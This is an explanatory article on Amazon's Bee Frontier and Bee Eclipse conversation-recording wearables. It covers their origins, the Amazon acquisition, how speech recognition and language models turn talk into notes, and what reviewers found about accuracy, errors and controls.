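# Amazon's Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse conversation-recording AI devices

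## What did Amazon launch, and where did Bee come from?

Bee is a family of small devices that pick up the conversations around their owner and turn them into written summaries, to-do lists and reminders. A San Francisco startup of the same name developed the first one, and Amazon bought the startup in 2025. On 15 October 2026 Amazon announced two more. Bee Frontier costs $74.99 and goes on the wrist or clips to clothing. Bee Eclipse costs $99.99, is about the size of a credit card and attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. The owner presses a button to start either device and later reads the results in an app.

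Amazon (2026) says it wants to help people remember everyday things, such as coffee plans made in passing, the details of a meeting, and the dish soap they said they would buy. For Eclipse, it describes a phone call in which relatives plan a holiday and the wearer wants a note of the arrival times and restaurants. The software can also recommend "personalized goals and actions" based on a conversation, according to CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations* (2026). Low (2026), in *Bee unveils two AI note-taking devices*, called the pair cheap and colorful, but warned that buyers will need the paid subscription, Bee Pro, to make the most of them.

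### Availability

Frontier went on sale on the day of the announcement, but Eclipse did not. Rao (2026) reported in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* that Eclipse would be "available soon" and that Amazon had given no date. Shoppers could only sign up for an email alert on its product page that day, according to Tech Stories Online's *Bee Frontier AI Wearable and Bee Eclipse Phone Attachment Listed on Amazon* (2026).

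Four days later, EconoTimes' *Amazon Sells Bee Frontier for $74.99, Plans Phone-Mounted Eclipse* (2026) still gave no release date for Eclipse. Amazon's *Latest news about devices and services*, an undated page of product announcements, lists the October launch post and no other item about Bee hardware. That is weak evidence of a delay, since Amazon could start shipping an announced product without publishing anything new. It is uncertain whether Eclipse has reached any buyers.

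Both product pages are on Amazon's US store. Before the launch, Bee shipped its older Bee Pioneer only within the United States and told customers elsewhere who had already ordered one to contact it for help. The company lists 40 languages that the Pioneer can process, so language is probably not the reason for the restriction.

### How software turns talk into notes

Bee uses speech recognition to turn sound into text, then a large language model to turn the text into notes, according to TWiT's *The Future of Personal AI*, a write-up of a podcast interview with the company's founders.

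Speech recognition starts from a microphone signal, which a computer stores as a series of numbers, commonly 16,000 for each second of speech. The software cuts the series into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch, because vowels and consonants differ in that pattern. A neural network then estimates which letters or word fragments best fit the sequence of slices. This network is a large mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted, using a great many recordings paired with their text, until it produces the right text. Because words such as "their" and "there" sound the same, the network also takes into account which words tend to occur together. The result is a transcript of the conversation. Identifying who said what is a separate task, and Bee prompts each new owner for a voice sample during set-up so that the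 software can recognize that person later.

A large language model is also a neural network, but it works on text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text to predict the next word fragment from the text before it, then train it further to follow instructions. A note-taking product gives the model the transcript and an instruction, such as to summarize the conversation and list whatever anyone promised to do. The model writes its answer one fragment at a time. Programmers don't have to write a rule for what counts as a promise, because the model learned in training how people usually talk about plans.

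That flexibility makes the notes useful, but it also requires judgment. After seeing Bee's first device in January 2025, Android Authority reported that if the wearer tells a friend they would like to look into an African vacation, Bee creates a task for it and schedules it for sometime soon, even though the wearer never asked for a reminder. The model has to infer whether a passing wish is an intention, and it can be wrong.

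Mistakes can enter at either stage. If the recognition software writes "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen", the language model will probably repeat the wrong number in the summary without marking it as uncertain. The language model can also add something plausible that nobody said. Amazon says Bee deletes the audio after processing it, so the wearer cannot play the conversation back to check.

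### Bee before Amazon

Maria de Lourdes Zollo, the chief executive, and Ethan Sutin, the chief technology officer, founded Bee. GeekWire reported that both had worked at Squad, a startup that Twitter acquired, and then at Twitter. Their colleagues at Bee came from companies including TikTok, Uber, Telegram and the self-driving car company Cruise, according to Bee's *Our mission is to build personal AI that puts people first*.

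GeekWire gives 2024 as Bee's founding year, but ETCentric's *Amazon Buying Startup Bee, Maker of the Pioneer AI Bracelet*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company was incorporated in 2022 as Bluush Inc. Both may be right if the legal entity came before the product. Bee raised $7 million from Exor, Greycroft, New Wave VC, Banana Capital and other investors in a seed round that closed in July 2024. Bloomberg put the total the company had raised at about $8.5 million.

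This was a small budget for a hardware company, and it shaped the product. The first prototype had a camera, which Zollo told Bloomberg was too expensive for a startup (*Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI*, The Star, 2026). Bee eventually sold the Pioneer, a $49.99 device with two microphones, a button and a light, but no screen. The wearer could put it on a wristband or a clip.

Bee's low price may have helped it outlast some of its rivals. Humane's AI Pin, a wearable assistant that cost $499, was off the market by the time Amazon bought Bee, and Rabbit's handheld R1 cost $199. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon buys wearable AI device maker Bee for an undisclosed sum* (2025) attributes Bee's apparently greater success to its cheaper hardware. That is a reasonable guess, but the article gives no sales figures, and Bee has claimed only that "thousands" of people rely on its product every day.

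From the beginning, the founders wanted to build more than a note-taker. In 2024 Zollo described a "cloud mirror" of the user's phone, a system with access to email and social media accounts that could send reminders and write messages on the user's behalf. Listening was a way to give the software enough context to do these tasks.

At the CES trade show in Las Vegas in January 2025, Android Authority asked Bee why it made a separate device when every customer already owned a phone with a microphone. The company said that Bee works best when it listens as much as possible, and that constant listening would drain a phone's battery too quickly, so the device needs its own. Android Authority found the answer convincing. Eclipse sits on the back of a phone but also has its own battery, which Amazon says lasts more than 21 days on a charge.

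At CES, Bee's app ran only on iPhones, and the founders promised an Android version within weeks. Before the October 2026 launch, Bee's shop page described the Android app as an early access build that the company was "not actively" supporting.

### The purchase

Zollo announced the sale to Amazon on LinkedIn in July 2025. Neither side disclosed the price. Amazon told Retail Dive that the parties had signed the deal but not yet closed it, and told GeekWire that Bee's employees had received offers to join. The eight-person team officially moved to Amazon that September.

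Zollo wrote that Amazon would help bring "truly personal, agentic AI" to more customers. Agentic AI is software that carries out tasks, such as sending an email, as well as answering questions. In January 2026, Bee's team wrote on Amazon's website that they had concluded they needed a partner with scale and expertise, and that they saw Bee and Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, as natural complements.

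Amazon at first said less about its own reasons. Its spokesperson spoke mainly about protecting customers' privacy, and GeekWire found it unclear how Bee would fit with the company's existing devices. Amazon had bought device startups before. Oreskovic (2025), in *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable*, grouped Bee with two of them, Ring, which makes video doorbells, and Eero, which makes home networking equipment. Retail Dive also saw commercial appeal in the subscription Bee was already planning, since Amazon's quarterly subscription revenue had just risen 9% to $11.7 billion. Amazon had not stated this as an aim, but a subscription, Bee Pro, did arrive with the October 2026 launch.

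Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president responsible for Alexa and Echo, said in the January 2026 Bloomberg interview that generative AI and the launch of Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on large language models, had made this a good time to try wearables again. Amazon had also been impressed by what Zollo's team had made and preferred to build on it rather than start from scratch.

The earlier attempt was Halo, a line of wristbands that tracked the wearer's health. It made little impact, and Amazon discontinued it in 2023. Bloomberg called the company's history with wearables "spotty" and said Amazon had been less dedicated to them than to its Kindle, Fire TV and Echo products. Like Halo, Bee can detect a speaker's mood.

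Halo's closure matters to anyone considering a Bee device because Bee's notes depend on software that runs on remote servers. If Amazon closed the service, the hardware would do little. The comparison is imperfect, since Halo was a health tracker in a market that already had Fitbit, and Amazon has now released a second generation of Bee hardware, which suggests some commitment. But Amazon has owned Bee for little more than a year, so its record with the product is short.

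### What Bee added by January 2026

The small team kept releasing software after the move. Its January 2026 account describes four additions:

- **Actions** connects Bee to the wearer's email and calendar. When the wearer mentions in conversation that they need to send a message or arrange a meeting, Bee can draft the email or create the invitation.
- **Daily Insights** looks for patterns over weeks, including trends in the wearer's feelings and changes in their relationships, and suggests personal goals.
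- **Voice Notes** lets the wearer press the button and dictate a thought.
- **Templates** fits a summary to its setting. A student might get a study plan from a lecture, and a salesperson a list of next steps from a client meeting.

The account lists all four features among updates that Bee had "shipped", but it describes Templates in the future tense, so it may have reached customers later than the others. Daily Insights goes furthest beyond note-taking. Participants can check a meeting summary against their memories, but the wearer has no simple way to test a statement that a relationship is changing, because it is an interpretation. Bee writes that customers compare Daily Insights to having a coach, but gives no figures.

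Rausch hinted in the same month that a larger revamp was coming, and Bloomberg took this as a sign that Bee might not last much longer as a separate brand. Both October devices still carry the Bee name, however. Zollo did not expect a single wearable to win, and spoke of a "constellation of devices" that people would choose from to suit their style. A phone attachment for people who do not want a wristband fits that description.

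### What was new in October 2026

Much of what Amazon presented in October already existed. The table compares Bee and Amazon's earlier descriptions of the product with what the launch added.

| Part of the product | Before 15 October 2026 | Added at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Bee Pioneer, $49.99 | Bee Frontier, $74.99, and Bee Eclipse, $99.99 |
| Notes | Summaries, to-dos, Daily Insights, Voice Notes | No new kind of note |
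| Where the wearer finds them | Phone app | Desktop app, and spoken answers through Alexa+ |
| Connected services | Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Contacts, Apple's HealthKit | Alexa+ and Amazon.com |
| Subscription | Planned | Bee Pro |

Frontier is a modest revision of the Pioneer. Both have two microphones and a battery that the company says lasts about a week. Frontier adds a softer band and a formal water-resistance rating. Eclipse has a new shape but performs a function that Bee already offered.

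The connections to Amazon's other businesses are a bigger change. A wearer who links Bee to Alexa+ can ask aloud for a meeting summary or the name of a book a friend recommended. The link to Amazon.com turns products mentioned in conversation into shopping suggestions. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations* that this shopping feature works only for Bee Pro subscribers who opt in. This was the first concrete indication of what Amazon meant to do with Bee, which GeekWire had been unable to determine fifteen months earlier.

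Bee promised that anyone who bought a Pioneer before 15 October 2026 would keep its existing features for free. Even these customers need Bee Pro for new features, such as the desktop app.

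## What are the two devices, and how do they turn talk into notes?

Frontier has no health sensors, although Rao compares it to a fitness band. Rao attributes Eclipse's longer claimed battery life to its larger size. The table compares both devices with the older Pioneer.

| | Bee Pioneer | Bee Frontier | Bee Eclipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Wristband or clip | Wristband or clip | Magnetic card for the back of a phone |
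| Microphones | Two | Two | Unconfirmed |
| Claimed battery life | 7 days | Up to 7 days | About 21 days |
| Charging | USB-C | USB-C | USB-C |
| Button | One, with several functions | One, for the microphone | One, for the microphone |
| Light | Green during capture | On during capture | Unconfirmed |
| Colors | Yellow and black bands | Onyx, Lavender, Sage | Silver, Midnight, Honey, Blush |
| Phones | iPhone, or Android 13 and later | iPhone, or Android 13 and later | The same, if the magnet holds |
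| Price | $49.99 | $74.99 | $99.99 |

The battery figures are the company's own. Bee describes the Pioneer's week of battery life as "160+ hours" and links it to "continuous AI presence", so the figure seems to assume near-constant use. Amazon has not said what use the 21-day figure assumes. The documentation for Bee's command-line tool, which lets wearers export their data, gives a battery life of 14 days without naming a device.

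Bee now offers an Android app in the United States with the same core features as the iPhone version. Eclipse attaches to the phone magnetically, and Rao mentions only "supported phones". Most iPhones since the iPhone 12 have a ring of magnets in the back, but many Android phones don't, so their owners would probably need a magnetic case.

### Microphones and phone calls

A report that Eclipse has four microphones is unconfirmed. Rao counts two on Frontier and gives no number for Eclipse. The evidence that Eclipse captures phone calls is stronger, since Amazon's example for it was a family call about a holiday. Bee's *Your personal wearable AI* also advertises AI that "processes both sides of every call", but doesn't name a device or a method. Eclipse may not be the only Bee device that does this, since Bee lists phone calls among the things its wearable captures.

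Apple does not let other companies' apps take the sound of a phone call directly from an iPhone, so a separate microphone is a natural workaround. How much it could pick up depends on how the wearer takes the call:

- **On speakerphone**, the other person's voice comes out of the phone aloud, and any Bee device nearby can pick up both people.
- **With the phone against the ear**, the other voice is faint. Eclipse would have an advantage here because it touches the phone. It could pick up sound leaking from the earpiece, or vibrations that the earpiece sends through the phone's body if it has a suitable sensor.
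- **With headphones**, the other voice never enters the room. A microphone on the phone would get only the wearer's half.

If Eclipse relies on sound alone, "every call" is too strong, because it could miss the other speaker when the user wears earbuds. People who usually take calls that way may want to test it before relying on the notes.

Additional microphones would help mainly with noise. Sound travels about 343 meters a second, so if two microphones are 2 centimeters apart, a voice from one side reaches the nearer one about 58 millionths of a second before the other. Software can shift one signal by that amount and add it to the other. The voice then lines up and gets stronger, while sounds from other directions don't line up and partly cancel. With four microphones, the software would have more delays to compare.

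Bee says its two-microphone system filters noise, but has not said whether it uses this method or at what stage the filtering happens. Bee promised "perfect understanding" even on a busy construction site on its Pioneer page, and repeats the promise in its newer FAQ without the word "perfect".

### Do the devices listen all day?

Sources disagree on whether Bee records continuously or only when the wearer turns recording on. Shukla (2026) headlined an article *Amazon's New Gadgets Include An AI Assistant That's Always Listening To You*. T3 reported in *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* that the wearer does not need to tap anything to start a recording. Steve Korshakov, who works on Bee at Amazon, called the device "essentially a microphone that records everything" in a conference talk (Korshakov, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal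 Agent*). But Amazon says that pressing the button once starts or stops capture, and that a green light shows when the device is recording.

Amazon's account is the most specific, and most others are compatible with it. The wearer has to press the button to begin, but capture can then continue through successive conversations until the wearer presses again or there is a period of silence. On the Pioneer, the wearer can set that period from 5 minutes to 24 hours. Rao gives 10 and 15 minutes as examples for Frontier.

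With the 24-hour setting, a wearer could press the button on Monday and still be recording on Thursday, because some sound each day would keep the silence from reaching 24 hours. With the 5-minute setting, the device would behave more like an ordinary voice recorder that switches itself off. Neither Amazon nor Bee describes a device that turns its own microphone back on. T3 may have meant that the wearer does not have to mark the start of each conversation once recording has started.

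Bee's wording adds to the confusion. Its Pioneer page calls a short press "mute/unmute", as if listening were the normal state, and its documentation says the wearable "continuously captures" speech.

Actual use seems closer to all day than to one meeting at a time. Korshakov estimates that a wearer captures about ten million tokens (words or fragments of words) a year. By a common rule of thumb of three English words for every four tokens, that would be about 7.5 million words a year, or 20,500 a day. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, this is more than two hours of speech a day. The estimate is rough, and Korshakov did not specify whether it includes text other than transcripts.

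### From sound to a labeled transcript

Bee has published much more about what its software produces than about how it works. Bee's *Realtime Sync*, a guide for programmers, lists the messages the system sends during a conversation. *Owl*, an open-source wearable project from 2024 whose test device was also named Bee, helps explain what happens between those messages. Its documentation traces the steps from speech to a displayed summary. This does not establish that today's Bee works the same way, and at least one large difference is that Owl saved the audio.

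In Owl's Bluetooth version, the wearable compressed the audio to about a third of its original size, because sending data used more power than anything else, and sent it to the phone, which passed it to a server. Bee has not documented how its own devices transfer audio, or what happens to speech when the phone is out of range. Android Authority's *I tried a new AI wearable at CES 2025 and actually came away impressed* (2025) reported that the phone turned the speech into text. According to Bee's more recent documentation, its protected cloud system does this, so the design has probably changed.

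Text from speech recognition arrives in short pieces while people are still talking. Each piece, called an utterance, comes with a speaker label and an identifier for its conversation.

**Division into conversations.** A device that stays on all day needs a way to separate one conversation from the next. Bee's system announces each new conversation, but the company has not explained how the system separates them. The Pioneer's wearer can influence the division by double-pressing the button to process or bookmark a conversation. For recordings uploaded in chunks, Owl looked for long silences, a method its developers called "naive and unreliable". A pause while someone looks for a file could split a meeting in two, and two meetings with no gap between them could end up in one summary.

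**Speaker labels.** Bee's transcripts call people "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. The company has not published its method, but most systems of this type use a neural network to turn each stretch of speech into a list of several hundred numbers, called a voice embedding. Developers train the network so that two clips of one person give similar lists and clips of different people give different ones. The software can then compare two lists, *a* and *b*, with a standard formula:

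similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, treated as arrows in space, so only their direction affects the result. A result near 1 means the voices are very similar. The software groups similar stretches of speech under one label, then compares each group with the voice sample the wearer gave during set-up. If a group is close enough to the sample, the software attributes it to the wearer.

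Everyone else is identified only by a number unless the software finds their name elsewhere, for example when somebody says it. Mistakes are more likely when people talk over each other or have similar voices. Bee's founders told Android Authority that the software could also ignore every voice except the wearer's, but that would make conversations seem one-sided. It would also remove half of the information needed for the summary.

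### From transcript to reminder

A new conversation can first appear as "processing". Once it is marked "processed", the entry can include a title and a short summary. The full record that a wearer can export also has a longer summary, the start and end times, the location, any suggested web links and the transcript.

Each exported transcript has a marker for whether it was made in real time, and in Bee's sample it is set to "false". Owl transcribed speech twice, quickly during the conversation and more thoroughly at the end. Bee may do the same, but it would then have to keep the audio at least until the conversation ended. The company says it processes speech in real time and deletes the audio immediately afterwards, but hasn't said how many seconds or minutes pass before deletion.

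To-dos now seem to need approval, whereas in 2025 Android Authority described tasks that were added automatically. Bee's *MCP*, a guide to connecting other AI assistants, includes commands to accept or dismiss a suggested to-do. This is a sensible precaution in case the software treats a passing wish as a plan. An accepted to-do can have an alarm, which makes it a reminder.

### A ten-minute example

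Suppose the wearer meets a colleague, Tom, in a café at 10:00 on Tuesday, 1 December 2026. They talk for ten minutes about a budget, and the wearer promises to send it by Friday. The table shows what happens to that conversation at each step. The contents are invented, but the results follow Bee's published formats where those exist. "Result only" marks a step whose output Bee describes without explaining how the step works.

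| Step | What it would produce | Documented by Bee? |
|---|---|---|
| Button press | Capture starts and the light turns green | Yes |
| Capture | 9.6 million sound samples, about 19 megabytes | No figures |
| Transfer to phone and cloud | About 6 megabytes, with compression like Owl's | No |
| Noise filtering | The same speech with less café noise | Result only |
| Speech recognition | About 1,500 words, including "I'll send you the budget by Friday" | Result only |
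| Division | One conversation, from 10:00 to 10:10 | Result only |
| Speaker labels | The wearer as Speaker 1 and Tom as Speaker 2 | Result only |
| Summary | "You and Tom discussed the budget. You will send it by Friday." | Result only |
| Suggested to-do | "Send Tom the budget", with an alarm on 4 December | Result only |
| Deletion | No audio, only text | Yes, but without exact timing |

The sizes are based on 16,000 audio samples a second at two bytes each. The text would take up less than 10 kilobytes, making it about two thousand times smaller than the audio, so keeping it for years takes little storage.

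Tom can easily understand the sentence about Friday, but the software has to get several steps right. It has to combine "Friday" with the date of the conversation to get 4 December. It also has to choose an hour for the alarm, since nobody mentioned one, and Friday evening might be too late. Finally, it has to change "you" to "Tom", which it can do only if it has his name.

A wrong speaker label would do more damage. If the software swapped the two speakers, the summary would attribute the promise to send the budget to Tom, and the wearer would get no to-do. The wearer could catch this by reading the transcript, but not by listening again. Bee Basic provides neither the transcript nor the suggested to-do, so the Friday reminder in this example requires Bee Pro.

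### What builds up over weeks

Bee also keeps "facts", short statements about the wearer's preferences, relationships, work and commitments. The café conversation might add "Works with Tom on the budget". Each fact has a date and sometimes tags, and Bee's export file separates confirmed facts from pending ones. The wearer can confirm, correct or delete them. Correcting or deleting them matters because people joke and exaggerate. Someone who says "I'm never flying again" after a delayed flight may not want a travel assistant to remember it. Bee's documentation does not explain whether the software relies on facts that are still pending.

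At the end of each day, the system writes a summary. It lists the day's conversations and places, and it summarizes email and calendar events if the wearer has linked those services. Android Authority saw one of Bee co-founder Ethan Sutin's summaries, which had a map of his trip from San Francisco to Las Vegas and a count of seven conversations.

The phone supplies much of the context that the microphones cannot:

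- **Location** shows where a conversation took place. Bee also groups places by how often the wearer visits them, so it can distinguish a regular café from a single stop.
- **Calendar** entries can show what a meeting was about and who was due to attend. In principle that could help identify Speaker 2 as Tom, but Bee has not said that it uses the calendar this way.
- **Photos** from the phone's gallery go with the day they belong to, and Bee says it adds context to them about places and moments.
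- **Health data** from Apple's HealthKit lets the software compare measurements such as sleep or heart rate with what was happening in the wearer's life, if the wearer shares them.

Daily Insights draws on all these records. Amazon gives the example of commitments that the wearer makes on Mondays and has dropped by Friday. To find such a pattern, the software would have to extract promises from several weeks of conversations, note their dates and check which to-dos the wearer completed. It would miss promises that the wearer kept without ticking them off and anything said while the microphone was off. It could also mistake a gap in the recording for a change in behavior.

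The wearer can also ask questions, such as "Who is John and how do I know him?", an example from Bee's *Your AI, your memory*. A language model could not efficiently reread millions of words for each question, so a system like this normally searches first and gives the model only the most relevant passages. Bee offers a keyword search and a semantic search, which looks for similar meaning instead of identical words. Semantic search typically works much like speaker labeling, except that the lists of numbers represent the meaning of a passage instead of the sound of a voice. A question about "the money plan for spring" could then find the café conversation even if nobody used those words.

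Korshakov described the larger aim as an agent that works continuously for the wearer. The agent runs on Bee's servers with a persistent memory and can keep working while the phone is offline, which is why the device can be so simple. The Pioneer, Frontier and Eclipse all send data to the same account, which Bee says a wearer can move from one phone to another. Bee also has an Apple Watch app, although the founders told Android Authority that Apple's restrictions kept it from doing everything the wearable does.

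## How well does Bee work in practice?

Reviewers have mostly found Bee good at summarizing meetings but less reliable during the rest of the day. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few journalists who compared the device's notes with their own memories, and most of them wore the older Pioneer.

The longest test was in early 2025, when Victoria Song of The Verge wore a Pioneer for a month. Digitpatrox's *Bee review* reposts Song's article. Magid's *Wearing a device that listens to everything you say and hear* describes a few weeks with a Pioneer. TechCrunch tried Bee in spring 2026, when the Pioneer was still the only model. The latest account is Siegler's *Bee Here Now* (2026). Siegler bought a Bee after the October launch, and its $75 price means it must have been a Frontier.

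| Tester | Device | When and how long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Pioneer | Early 2025, one month | Product demo, office, restaurant, bus, home |
| Magid | Pioneer | 2025, a few weeks | Everyday life, including near a television |
| TechCrunch | Pioneer | Spring 2026 | Meetings and a film night |
| Siegler | Frontier | October 2026, ten days at most | With family and at a hotel bar |

There seem to be no reviews of Eclipse yet. That is unsurprising, since Rao reported that Amazon had announced it without a sale date.

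Shorter verdicts vary. Quinn, in *Skeptic's hands-on review*, called Bee "distressingly, upsettingly good" in 2026, before Frontier existed. This praise shows that Bee can win over a doubter, but not how often its notes are right. Android Authority, which saw only a demonstration by the founders in January 2025, liked the device but called a sample daily summary "AI slop".

### Why meetings go best

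Song wore the Pioneer to a demonstration of a machine that prints make-up foundation. A couple of hours later, the app had a summary with the main talking points and some pricing details that Song had already forgotten, but it had the wrong name for the product. Song still concluded that Bee was most helpful for meetings.

A year later, TechCrunch also found the meeting summaries useful, even though the transcripts behind them were messy. The language model can use context to make up for transcription errors. If people say "budget" ten times in a meeting and the software mishears it once, the model can work out the right word from the other nine. People in meetings also tend to stay on one subject and state their decisions aloud, which gives the model more context.

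A product name has less of this protection, because it may come up only once or twice and the software may never have encountered it. Limitless, a rival recording pendant, has the same problem. Its maker tells customers to add names and industry jargon to a custom dictionary if the software keeps getting them wrong (Liou, *Troubleshoot & Improve Transcripts, Summaries & Saved Voices*).

Engineers usually measure this kind of mistake with the word error rate:

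word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the software replaced with a wrong one, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number people said. Bee's product page advertises "advanced speech recognition" but gives no error rate. If the rate were 5%, a ten-minute conversation of 1,500 words would contain 75 errors, and a day with 20,500 words of speech would contain about 1,000. Most would be harmless, but the formula counts a wrong "the" and a wrong price equally, so even a published rate would not show how often the notes mislead someone.

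### Who said it

At dinner, the Pioneer had trouble telling Song, a friend and the waiter apart. Song tried labeling the speakers by hand but soon tired of it. TechCrunch's reviewer still had to label speakers by hand in spring 2026.

Siegler's experience was much better. Frontier identified the members of Siegler's family by name without having been given samples of their voices. The software may have improved, but a family is also an easier test than a restaurant. The same few people talk every day and often use each other's names, while a waiter who says two sentences gives the software very little speech to compare.

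Wrong speaker labels matter more in Bee than in a plain transcript. Co-founder Ethan Sutin told Magid that the summaries focus on what the wearer said and use other people's speech as context. If the software mistakes a friend for the wearer, the summary focuses on the wrong person. Song found that Bee had attributed events in other people's lives to Song. The same mistake could put a friend's promise on the wearer's to-do list.

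### Events that never happened

The app made its worst errors on the parts of the day when nobody was trying to speak clearly. On the day of the make-up demonstration, Song also had video meetings, talked to a colleague, went to dinner and took a bus home. That night the app described a conversation about a patient in Louisiana who seemed to be harming someone. It also described Song and a friend driving and reminiscing about childhood, with a "rocky sound" that might mean car trouble.

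There was no car, and Song thought the sound came from the bus and that another passenger might have been talking about the patient. The summary also treated "Petey", the name of Song's cat, as a place.

Bee then used some of this to suggest five to-dos, including an urgent check on the patient and an inspection of the car. Only one, a reminder to contact a video team about the make-up machine, was useful. One day is too small a sample to estimate an error rate, but it shows how a mistake can spread from the transcript to the summary and then to the to-do list.

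Song called the results "fanfiction". *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You* went further, but "lies" is misleading because the software had no intention to deceive. More likely, the microphones picked up scraps of speech from several people on the bus. A human note-taker would probably have written nothing, but the language model had to produce a summary, so it connected the scraps into a story.

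Some of the details Bee invented were smaller and harder to dismiss. Bee listed as a fact that Song had only moderately enjoyed *Only Lovers Left Alive*, a film Song loves. It also suggested filing a claim in a parking-app settlement and supplied a notice number. The lawsuit was real, but Song searched four email inboxes without finding the notice. Magid had a better experience. Most of the facts Bee listed were correct, including a birth date and a list of medicines, but some were wrong.

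### Television, songs and a promised fix

In 2025 Bee often could not distinguish a broadcast from a conversation. After Song watched an episode of *Abbott Elementary*, a comedy about teachers in Philadelphia, Bee suggested following news of a local transit strike because it might affect Song's students, though Song is not a teacher. Bee also took lyrics from Kendrick Lamar's "tv off" to be about an acquaintance who liked mustard and turning off televisions. Song began muting the device or wearing headphones during shows. Magid also reported that Bee had mistaken television dialogue for personal conversation a few times.

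The founders told both reviewers that a software update would solve this. Maria de Lourdes Zollo, Bee's chief executive, called it "liveness detection". Bee showed some sign of progress by spring 2026, when it recognized TechCrunch's film night as a film.

That is encouraging, but a film may be one of the easier cases because it has music and a plot, and a language model may already know the dialogue. A podcast in which two people discuss their week sounds much more like an ordinary conversation. It is unclear how well Bee now handles podcasts, radio or music, so a wearer who has these on all day might still want to mute the device.

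### The first account of Frontier

Siegler's review is the most favorable of the four. Siegler bought the device "almost on a whim" and was surprised by how good the summaries and suggested actions were. Siegler found the output "Maybe not 100% accurate", but close enough to help someone remember.

In the most striking example, a hotel charged Siegler for a drink Siegler had not ordered. Bee had captured the conversation with the bartender, and its summary matched Siegler's memory. This is a good use for Bee, because few people take notes when they order a drink. But the incident is modest evidence of accuracy, since the hotel disagreed and Siegler had only a summary. Siegler wrote that Bee could also make a recording. That conflicts with Amazon's statement that "no audio is ever stored", so Siegler may have meant a transcript.

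Most of the improvement over those twenty months or so probably came from better speech recognition and language models rather than Frontier's hardware. Both devices have two microphones, and the software that writes the notes runs on Bee's servers, so Pioneer owners should have benefited too. Some of the difference may also come from the tests, because Song wore the device for at least three times as long, in noisier places, and checked its summaries every night.

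For these reasons, the 2025 reviews are now a poor guide to how often Bee makes mistakes, though they still help show in which situations mistakes are most likely.

### No recording to check

Wearers who pay for Bee Pro can check a summary they doubt against the transcript. Song did this after the dinner and found that the friends had not discussed childhood memories. Song could catch the mistake this way because the language model had introduced it in the summary.

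The transcript does not help users check a summary when the speech recognition was wrong. If a plumber says "I can't come on Thursday" and the software writes "I can come on Thursday", the summary will repeat the error, and Bee may suggest a reminder to be at home on Thursday. Because the incorrect sentence is plausible, nothing in the app would reveal the error.

With saved audio, the wearer could check what was said in seconds. Hedy, another AI note-taking app, lets users play back one speaker's turns while it highlights the matching text, as long as the recording is still on the device. Bee deletes the audio, which protects the people it records, but the wearer then has to call the plumber to check.

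Checking also gets harder with time. The wearer may remember a conversation well enough to spot a mistake that evening, but a month later they are reading the notes because they have forgotten it. Bee once listed as a fact that Song dislikes German sausages. Song remembered saying something like that to colleagues, but also remembered muting Bee for the whole event. Song could not tell whether Bee had heard the remark on another occasion or got the information some other way.

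When a mistake would be serious, as with a price, a deadline or a dose of medicine, it is safer to confirm the detail in writing the same day.

### Battery and controls

Song's Pioneer lasted three to seven days on a charge, depending on how often Song muted it. Bee claims seven days. If three days reflects heavy use, someone who records all day would need to charge the device about twice a week. Siegler gave no battery figure for Frontier, so Amazon's battery claims for the two new devices still need independent tests.

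The controls caused more serious trouble. Song found the Pioneer's button fiddly and disliked the lack of an off switch. Song handed the device to a photographer, believing it was disconnected, and later found transcripts of a private conversation the photographer had during the shoot. Similar connection problems happened more than once. When Song asked about this, Bee said that the device still displays an ongoing conversation after a disconnection but receives no new transcripts. If that is right, the device was probably still connected during the shoot.

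Song's Pioneer showed a red light when it was muted, which confused a table of journalists because many people associate red with recording.

The Unmute Podcast Network's *Digital Bytes*, a technology podcast with a focus on accessibility, found that the Pioneer's app mostly worked with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, although some buttons had no labels. It also criticized inconsistent recording notifications and the lack of vibration. Together, these faults could leave a blind wearer, who can't rely on a light, unsure whether the microphone was on. A short buzz when recording starts and two when it stops would be a simple remedy.

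### Does it help people remember?

Some users say Bee helps them a great deal. On Bee's website, one customer with a hearing impairment calls it one of the most helpful tools in their daily life. Another, who has ADHD, writes that they used to be very forgetful and have now noticed patterns in how they interact with people. A third compares it to "a second memory". Sutin told Magid that several people with memory problems, including some who had suffered a stroke, had written to the company about how Bee had helped them.

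These accounts are plausible. Someone with hearing loss can miss part of a conversation and read it later, and someone with ADHD may benefit from a list of promises they did not have to stop and write down. But Bee chose which testimonials to publish, and it is unlikely to have chosen any from people who gave up on the device. The site also shows a 4.8 App Store rating, which has a similar problem because people who stop using an app often don't rate it. All eight testimonials are dated between January and 13 October, so they cannot be about Frontier or Eclipse.

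Unlike live captions, a summary that arrives after a conversation does not help a person with hearing loss reply during it.

Bee's product page cites no controlled study of whether the device improves memory or work, and the reviews were not controlled studies. The closest research, *Memoro* (Zulfikar, Chan and Maes, 2024), tested a different wearable assistant, which listens to conversations and offers very short reminders of things the wearer heard earlier. Twenty people used it during a live conversation. The design reduced the time they spent operating the device and made them more confident in what they recalled, without harming the quality of the conversation. This supports the general idea of a wearable memory aid, but the experiment was small and short, and people can be confident in a wrong memory.

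In a good test of Bee, the same people would spend some weeks with the device and some without it, in random order. Researchers would use an independent record of what participants had promised to check how many commitments they remembered and kept. They would also need to measure the time participants spent correcting notes and count the false to-dos they acted on.

Such a study should also look for harm. Bee misses whatever people don't say aloud. Song's own diary for the day of the demonstration had several paragraphs about a sensitive text exchange, but Bee captured none of it. A wearer who relies on the daily summary could end up with a record that omits some of what mattered most.

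Song did not always welcome having a record of conversations. Bee had captured a phone argument between Song and a cousin, and rereading it reminded Song why the two had fought. Song dwelled on it for several days and eventually deleted the conversation to forgive the cousin.

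## Can Amazon read what Bee hears?

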